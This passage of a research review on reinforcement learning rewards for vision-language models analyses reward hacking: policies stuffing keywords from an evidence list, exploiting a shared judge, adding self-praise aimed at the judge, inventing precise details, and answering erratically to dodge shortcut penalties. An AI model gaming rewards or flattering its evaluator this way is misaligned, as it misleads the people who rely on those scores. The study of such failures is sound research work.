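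The judge also scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale from 0 to 10. With the form-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses got worse, three times its hacking rate, so many declined without meeting the definition of hacking. With the answer check, the model's average score rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its responses still got worse. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, since two responses sampled from an unchanged model would rarely get identical scores. The 8B model's average rose by only 0.01 points.

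When the team added questions whose risk was unclear, the hacking rate with the answer check rose by three to five points at every size. They added these questions to both training and testing, so the increase may simply reflect a harder test.

In a separate stress test, the reward did not depend on the question. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for length. GRPO was the most resistant to this reward. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group, remained vulnerable, while DAPO became much more resistant between 2B and 8B. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which may partly explain its greater resistance. If one of eight responses earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the highest-scoring response has an advantage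 of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. The set-ups also differed in how they penalized drift from the starting model, so the ranking may not carry over to other settings.

### Why naming objects pays

Adding keyword evidence raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points in four comparisons, or roughly 7 to 11 responses out of 320. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but since all four are increases, the evidence check more likely than not did some harm.

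The formula shows how a policy could exploit the check. After weighting, the bonus for naming listed items is

evidence bonus = 0.75 · √(share of the list that appears in the response)

With 19 single-word entries, the first match adds 0.17 and the last adds 0.02. Each extra word lowers the reward by only 0.01, so the policy gets the highest reward by naming every entry on the list, whether or not it helps answer the question. VLM-R1's policy similarly learned to box every object named in the prompt. The full bonus of 0.75 would also cancel the penalty for refusing a harmless question.

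Yao and colleagues call this keyword stuffing and attribute the higher rates to it. They also warn against it in their instructions for the VLM judge, giving the example of a stock refusal that only adds that the image contains knives.

Another change to the reward could also do harm. It subtracts up to 1.6 points, depending on what share of the response's content words appear in neither the reference nor the list. If the reference recommends pruning old canes and the response recommends trimming old stems, the penalty treats "trimming" and "stems" as hallucinations. This may push the policy toward copied vocabulary or very safe phrases. Counting the listed objects in responses before and after training, and training once without the penalty, would help separate the two explanations.

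### Does the verifier's reliability decide the matter?

On the chart task, evidence checked by a VLM lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the verifier's reliability determines whether visual evidence helps, and they say the comparison varies only the verifier.

That description is wrong because the keyword result comes from the safety task and the VLM result from the chart task. A model that answers chart questions has little reason to refuse, and the correct answer is usually a value or a label. Evidence might help more on charts whichever verifier is used. The two rewards also have different scales. The keyword terms range from −1.6 to +0.75, while the VLM's verdict adds 1 point for a well-supported response, adds 0.25 for a partly supported one, and subtracts 1 for an unsupported one. Refusals skip the VLM judge and get 0.

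A further problem is that, according to the appendix, Qwen3-VL-235B judged responses both for the VLM-based reward and in the final evaluation. Another passage states that the scoring model was never used during training and is therefore independent of the reward. That can be true of the other runs, but not of a run trained with this VLM judge. If the policy learned to write responses that Qwen3-VL-235B wrongly rates as well supported, the same model might make the same mistake in the test, an advantage the keyword-trained policies did not have.

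The two sets of instructions differ, and the final judge also gets a reference answer, so the overlap doesn't make the 8.5% meaningless. But the improvement is only 1.5 points, which a modest bias could produce.

The appendix also presents the VLM-based reward as a variant for the safety task, with the same scores for answering and refusing. The obvious comparison would have been to train on that task with both versions of the reward. The limitations section describes validation on chart reasoning as ongoing work, which adds to the confusion.

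The conclusion is still plausible, since a list of nouns should be less likely to score well with a judge that takes the meaning of sentences into account. But it doesn't follow that rules are unreliable and models are reliable, because the answer term is also a keyword check, and adding it coincided with the largest improvement in the study. Word overlap seems to work better when the words come from a reference answer to the question than from a list of everything in the picture.

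Keywords can also inflate a model judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a text system that rewrote its own prompts to raise a judge's scores. After detecting that the judge favoured certain terms, it began opening every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The paper also shows how easily developers can overestimate a judge. After tuning on 15 cases, its judge's exact agreement with human labels was 80%, but on the full set of 54 it was only 51.9%.

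In their audit of rubric rewards, Yu and colleagues compared verifiers on the same responses, so differences between tasks cannot explain the results. When a language model gave every verdict itself, instead of leaving the comparison of values to a rule, the share of responses without a final answer that wrongly got credit rose from 11.5% to 15.1%. For responses written to fool the judge, it rose from 18.0% to 21.2%. Each increase amounts to only eight or nine responses out of 250. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, so testing only those would have missed the difference. The rule was safer than the language model here, but it compared one extracted number, which is much stricter than counting matching words.

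Yao and colleagues advise leaving visual evidence out of the reward if only keyword matching can verify it, and using a VLM judge or a strict gate like PEARL's instead. This advice is sensible for long lists of objects, but it goes too far as a general rule, because in *Perception Before Reasoning* a reward combining keywords, image similarity and a length penalty came with a small gain.

### What a clean comparison would need

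A controlled test would train three policies from the same starting model on the same task: one with no reward for visual evidence, one rewarded by keyword checks, and one rewarded by a VLM judge. The two evidence rewards should have the same range and treat refusals the same way. Repeating all three runs on the chart task would show whether the result depends on the task.

The test set would also have to be larger. By the usual rule for 80% power, detecting a difference of 2.2 points at a hacking rate of around 26% takes about 6,300 questions per policy. Testing all the policies on the same questions would reduce that number, but 320 questions is very few. Several training runs per reward would show how much the results vary by chance.

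The final judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and use different criteria. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, did this with text. A Qwen model judged responses during training, while a Llama model scored 1,000 test responses with a separate rubric. The researchers treated score differences within about 0.03 as ties.

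A judge from the same model family doesn't always exaggerate a gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), another text study, the same-family judge was more lenient than an outside judge where the two disagreed, yet the measured improvement on 12 tasks was 0.069 with the same-family judge and 0.129 with the outside one. The bias is worth measuring because its direction is hard to predict.

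Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may reflect the biases of their model judge. A policy that learns to convince one judge may also convince others, as in Zhou's experiments, so human annotators should label a sample of responses from each run without knowing which reward produced them.

### Praise addressed to the judge

A policy can also exploit a judge by writing that its own response is good. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports this from training VLMs on 600,000 examples from six kinds of task. Rules checked most of the answers, but Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, scored captions and other open-ended responses from 1 to 10 by comparing each with a reference answer.

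In early runs, the policy began adding comments about its own work. One response ended by saying it "satisfies all requirements", and another called its own description exhaustive. In the taxonomy of Wang and colleagues, this is exploitation of the evaluator rather than a shortcut around the task.

Sarch and colleagues changed the judge's instructions so that any self-evaluation or note to the judge earns the lowest score, however good the rest of the response is. The new instructions also require a lower score for padding and inflated language. The team reports that this overcame the problem, but it gives only examples, not rates from before and after the change.

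Such a rule can work even if the judge often overlooks the praise. The training program converts scores of 1 to 10 into rewards of 0 to 1. Suppose an honest response scores 8, for a reward of 0.78, and undetected praise raises the score to 9, for a reward of 0.89. If the judge detects the praise, the reward is 0. Adding praise then raises the average reward only if the judge detects it less than one time in eight.

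The same policy also invented details, such as a "15px vertical gap" between two fields in a screenshot and exact colour codes. These are harder to catch than self-praise because the judge doesn't see the image and can't reliably detect false precision from the wording. It can mark the details down as padding or because the reference doesn't mention them, but it can't tell an invented measurement from a correct one.

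Removing the judge would probably have made open-ended responses worse. When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without open-ended tasks, its average on three tests of open-ended responses fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it began giving terse answers to everything. Better instructions to the policy raised this to 47.7, and adding open-ended tasks with the judge raised it to 70.6. As in Yao and colleagues' study, training and evaluation share a judge. *Vero* uses Qwen3-32B again wherever a benchmark needs a text-only judge, and a related Qwen model where the judge must see the image. Part of the gain on open-ended responses could therefore reflect how Qwen judges score.

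## Training on gray images: whether reward taught the model to look

Much of the evidence for perception rewards comes from benchmarks with known answers, which avoid the problem of a biased judge. But a policy's score can rise even if it reads images no better than before. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye and colleagues measured how much of a typical gain requires images in training by removing them during training and restoring them for the test.

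In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K problems, rewarding only correct answers. They trained one version with the real diagrams. For the others, they replaced the diagram with a caption or a uniform gray canvas, or removed it. The test had 601 other problems, all with real diagrams. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of them.

| Training input besides the question | Gain on the test, in points | Share of the real-image gain |
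|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Caption of the diagram | 17.1 | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% |

The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 23.5% to 48.3% when trained with real diagrams and to 42.8% when trained with gray canvases, so gray training produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams (95% interval, 64% to 92%). On the 497 problems where the untrained 3B model already gave an answer that the scoring program could extract, gray training still produced 51% of the gain, so better answer formatting doesn't explain the result.

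A model can learn from a gray canvas because the text of a geometry problem sometimes contains enough to work out or guess the answer. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning that led to the right answer, such as setting up an equation and solving it. In the bar chart example, rollout E read both bars correctly but subtracted wrongly. Practice in subtraction would correct the answer without changing how the model reads bars.

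The trained models still needed the diagrams in the test. Without them, no version gained more than five points. A gain can therefore depend on images at test time even if the model didn't learn from images in training, so a higher benchmark score doesn't establish better perception.

The other 48% of the 3B model's gain doesn't measure improved perception either. The untrained model solved 9.0% of the test problems when given a gray canvas, about half its rate with diagrams. Training with real diagrams therefore probably produced more groups with both right and wrong answers, and so more signal for learning any skill, including algebra.

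An earlier experiment gave similar figures. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained the same two models on Geometry3K with blank images and tested them on four other mathematics benchmarks. Going by average scores, training with blank images gave the 3B model 50% of the normal gain and the 7B model 86%. The 7B model did slightly better after training with randomly mismatched images (54.2) than with the right ones (53.5). That difference could easily be chance, but both scores are well above the untrained model's 50.9.

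Both teams trained only Qwen2.5-VL models. Ye and colleagues cite other work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards, so this family may benefit more than most from training without images.

*Perception-R1*'s test on 50 problems also found little change in perception after answer-only training, but with far less data. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) transplanted layers from models trained with reinforcement learning into models without that training. The transplants mainly improved reasoning and the link between vision and reasoning.

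### Reading, finding and discovering

To see which visual skills training changes, Ye and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked for a coordinate in three ways. Here is how the questions differ for the point K8, which is the lowest in its plot:

| Task | Help in finding the point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked value | its name and an arrow | What is the x-coordinate of K8? |
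| Finding a named target | its name | What is the x-coordinate of K8? |
| Discovery | only a relation | What is the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate? |

Each plot has a twin with one change, such as point K8 moving from (−1, −1) to (6, −1). For the separate sets of marked and named points, Ye and colleagues gave credit only when both twins were answered correctly, but they counted each discovery answer individually.

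Ordinary training on Geometry3K improved the 3B model's reading of marked values by 14.3 points with real diagrams and by 13.8 with gray canvases. It hardly affected finding named points, where the changes were +1.8 and −2.8. The one skill that clearly improved therefore did so even when the model saw no diagrams in training. Discovery showed a similar pattern after training on ViRL39K, a broader set of image questions. The 3B model gained between 4 and 10 points, and the versions trained without images finished within 4 points of the one trained with real images.

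An answer reward can improve perception. The 7B model's score for finding named points rose by 3.5 after training on real diagrams, which is unlikely to be chance. It rose by 1.2 after training on gray canvases, which could be chance.

### When longer training makes a skill worse

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B model for 400 steps, with real images throughout. In two independent runs, its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. They call this loss "grounding corrosion". The intermediate scores complicate the picture:

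| Step | Run 1, Geometry3K | Run 1, named points | Run 2, Geometry3K | Run 2, named points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 45.0% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |

The benchmark score peaked at step 200 and then fell too. At the peak, accuracy on named points was still within a percentage point of its starting value, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the best benchmark score would have avoided almost all of the loss. But the benchmark score is a poor warning sign, because in the first run it was nearly the same at steps 100 and 400, although accuracy on named points differed by seven percentage points.

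The cause of the loss is unknown. Compared with the 100-step experiment, these runs were longer, trained the vision encoder as well, used unfiltered problems and added a format reward.

The three gray-trained models made many of the same errors. In the 100-step experiment, each failed on 45 to 51 pairs of named points that the untrained model had solved. All three failed on 39 of these pairs, and their wrong answers were almost always identical. The most common wrong answer was 1 instead of −1, which looks like a dropped minus sign. Models trained with real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the training images can't be the cause. Reinforcement seems to strengthen some misreadings the model was already prone to.

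### The same reward on different questions

Ye and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the questions but not the reward. Each question should be impossible to answer without the image, and the policy should get it right only some of the time, so that GRPO has differences in reward to learn from.

The training set uses 720 generated scenes with 8 or 12 points, each paired with a twin. Every plot has a discovery question and a simpler one that asks which point fits the relation. In some pairs the target moves, in others a different point becomes the target, and in the rest the image changes but the answer doesn't. Without the image, the untrained 7B model got only 133 of 46,080 sampled answers right. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format.

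The main test used new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training image:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reading a marked value | Finding a named target | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.0% | 62.0% | 42.5% |
| Gray canvases, 30 steps | 64.0% | 68.0% | 38.5% |
| Real plots, 30 steps | 82.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Real plots, 100 steps | 89.0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |

The gray-canvas version trained for only 30 steps, so the fair comparison for discovery is between 74.0% and 38.5%. The difference averaged 35.4 points over four seeds and hardly varied. The model also improved at two tasks that were not in the training set, reading marked values and finding named points.

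A weakness of this control is that the policy almost never answered correctly with gray canvases, so it had little reward to learn from after it learned the format. Almost any training fails under those conditions. The result shows that the gain came from the images, but it doesn't show what the policy would learn if it could see the images and also had an easier way to earn the reward.

In the caption control, Ye and colleagues kept the same plots but added captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which hadn't seen the questions. From the captions alone, the untrained model answered 58% of discovery questions about 8-point scenes and 44.5% about 12-point scenes. By step 30, the policy trained with captions was answering 97% to 99% of its training questions correctly, so it earned about the same reward as the policy trained without them. But when tested with images alone, it had gained only 12.0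 points on discovery questions, little more than a third of the 32.3 points gained without captions. Supplying the captions in the test raised its accuracy to at most 65.5%.

The training reward was also a bad guide to when to stop training. In the main run, it passed 0.97 by step 13, but discovery on the denser scenes kept improving until step 75.

The vision encoder stayed frozen in all these runs, so each plot produced the same vectors before and after training. The language model learned to use them better. This kind of training therefore can't recover details that the encoder loses.

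### How far the skill transfers

Before creating the training set, Ye and colleagues built a separate test of finding named points. The 7B model's score rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on the test's pairs, and from 72.8% to 93.7% on a regenerated version. At step 30, the gain on the original test was 16.2 points when the model trained on real plots and 0.2 points when it trained on gray canvases.

Transfer outside this kind of task was weak. On a separate set of marked plots in another visual style, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 70.7%, or to 72.7% in a second run. A test on tables couldn't show much improvement because the untrained model already scored 99.3%.

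Training on nothing but constructed plots also damaged other abilities. After 30 steps, MathVista had fallen from 68.2% to 53.2% and the visual-skills test BLINK from 53.6% to 45.7%. Mixing one third constructed questions with two thirds ordinary ones from ViRL39K avoided this damage:

| Share of constructed questions | Discovery, 20 points, change | Held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
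| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

The one-third mixture is the practical choice, although a model trained on it scores about three points lower on ordinary questions than one trained the ordinary way. It raised the BLINK score by only 1.1 points, so the model learned to find points in plots without getting much better at perception in general.

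The questions have to require the particular skill that the developer wants, not just the image. Training on a second constructed set, with 3,000 pairs from three question templates, improved the ability to read marked values by 15 to 23 points but didn't improve the ability to find named values. The approach is still untested on photographs, where it is harder to make sure that a question requires the image.

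### A new task in place of a new reward

These results suggest that changing the task can make the ordinary answer reward work almost like a perception reward, without a judge model. When the answer is a single coordinate, two misreadings are unlikely to cancel out the way they did in rollout C.

The approach still needs outside information. The program that draws a plot has every coordinate, but someone has to label photographs, as they do for rules that check bounding boxes. Captions and long explanations can't be checked against a single value, so rewards for descriptions are still useful for them and for questions that require a long chain of reasoning after the model reads the image.

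None of the perception rewards in earlier sections appears to have gone through a gray-image test. Ye and colleagues point out that the same is true of the two closest training tasks: ViCrit, where the model finds an error planted in a caption, and Visual Jigsaw, where it reorders the shuffled pieces of an image.

The test would be especially informative for Vision-SR1, whose second pass gives the policy practice in reasoning from text. If Vision-SR1 kept its lead over answer-only training when both used gray images, the lead would probably come from that practice. The test would be less informative for rewards based on bounding boxes, since a policy can earn almost no reward by drawing boxes on a gray image.

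*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. They estimated what limits a model by giving it a stronger model's description of the image and counting how many of its errors this fixed. They also let the stronger model answer from the weaker one's description. Reinforcement learning raised scores less on benchmarks where better descriptions fixed more errors. The estimate of perception errors may be too high, because an error counted as fixed if any attempt succeeded, and the test for perception errors allowed four attempts while the test for reasoning errors allowed two.

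They then raised the weight of Vision-SR1's visual reward. This didn't consistently produce larger gains where perception was the bigger problem, although it should have if the reward mainly trained perception. Still, Vision-SR1 beat plain GRPO on PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, by 23.7 to 21.3 with Qwen3-VL-2B and by 29.1 to 25.7 with the 4B model. These are single runs, but they make it unlikely that the visual reward does nothing for perception.

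Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared rewards in the same kind of controlled setting they used to test CLIP on graphs and Sudoku grids. A reward from a stronger model improved perception nearly as much as one based on the true contents of the image, and clearly more than self-rewarding did.

Training only on the tokens that depend most on the image doesn't seem to be a good alternative. In *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they removed the image, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on those. With the top 20% of tokens, the model scored 38.6 on MathVerse, compared with 50.8 when GRPO trained on all tokens.

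### Penalising answers that ignore the video

Another option is to lower the reward when an answer doesn't depend on the visual input. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tried this in June with Qwen3-VL-8B and multiple-choice questions about videos. A program shuffled the frames of each video, and the policy answered again:

reward = base reward − λ · h

The base reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct format. h is 1 if the original answer is correct and stays the same after the shuffle, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the penalty's strength.

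Without a penalty, the share of answers that shuffling left unchanged stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then jumped to about 91% by step 24. A second seed produced almost the same curve. Stronger penalties lowered the level at which this share settled:

| λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
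| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% |

Xu interprets the lower accuracy as the loss of points that the model had earned without watching. The penalty itself could also explain the drop. If a question asks for the colour of a car, the answer shouldn't change with the order of the frames. With λ at 1, a correct and unchanged answer earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, so the policy gets more reward for answering such questions wrongly.

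The policy can also avoid the penalty by answering erratically. Based on the table, about 72% of wrong answers stayed the same after shuffling when λ was 0, compared with about 22% when λ was 2. With five options, a random second answer would match the first 20% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and sensitive to the order rose from 4% to 17%, so the model may have learned to use the order somewhat more, but much of the apparent improvement could come from erratic answers.

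Xu also varied when the penalty began, applying it with λ at 1 for 50 steps from different checkpoints. The unchanged share fell to 60% when the penalty began before the jump, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began after the shortcut was established. Xu concludes that early intervention works better.

The run with the same penalty from the start doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its unchanged share rose to 89% before falling to 67%. So an early penalty didn't reliably prevent the shortcut, and a late one might have worked with more than 50 steps. These results all come from one model and mostly from single runs. The sudden jump is the best-supported result because two seeds reproduced it.

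### Questions with several images

When a question comes with several images, a model can also look at one and ignore the others. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that a single image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question text alone was enough for another 3.0%. Two models from different developers did most of the checking, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

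The team then tested 23 open models with all images but one turned gray, and calculated how much of the benefit of the images remained:

recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

The median was 78% on questions the check had rejected and 18% on those it had kept. But even on questions that need several images, models often seem to rely on one. For three models the team examined closely, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one of the images. Picking a wrong option at random would produce a match about half the time.

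An answer reward can't correct this, because an answer based on one image gets the same reward as one that combines several. Cho and colleagues trained three models on about 49,000 multi-image questions. The scores below are averages across seven kinds of task in their filtered benchmark.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 58.7 | 65.7 |
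| GRPO | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Best of four other methods | 43.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
| CICA | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.6 |

CICA, the team's own method, keeps the answer reward but distributes it unevenly over the response. For each token, it compares the probability with all images visible to the highest probability with only one visible:

σ = log p(token | all images) − log p(token | best single image)

Suppose one image shows the 2019 bar and another the 2020 bar. In "the second bar is taller", "taller" depends on both images, so its σ is high and it gets a larger share of the credit or blame. A number read from one bar has a σ near zero. If the response has already stated both heights, "taller" follows from the text, and CICA gives it no extra weight.

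Shuffling the σ values among tokens lowered the Qwen2.5-VL-7B score to 41.3, slightly below plain GRPO, so the benefit depends on choosing the right tokens. CICA's lead was largest when all the images were visible, which suggests that the model had learned to combine them. When the answer is wrong, PAPO still rewards dependence on the image, whereas CICA increases the penalty on the tokens that need several images.
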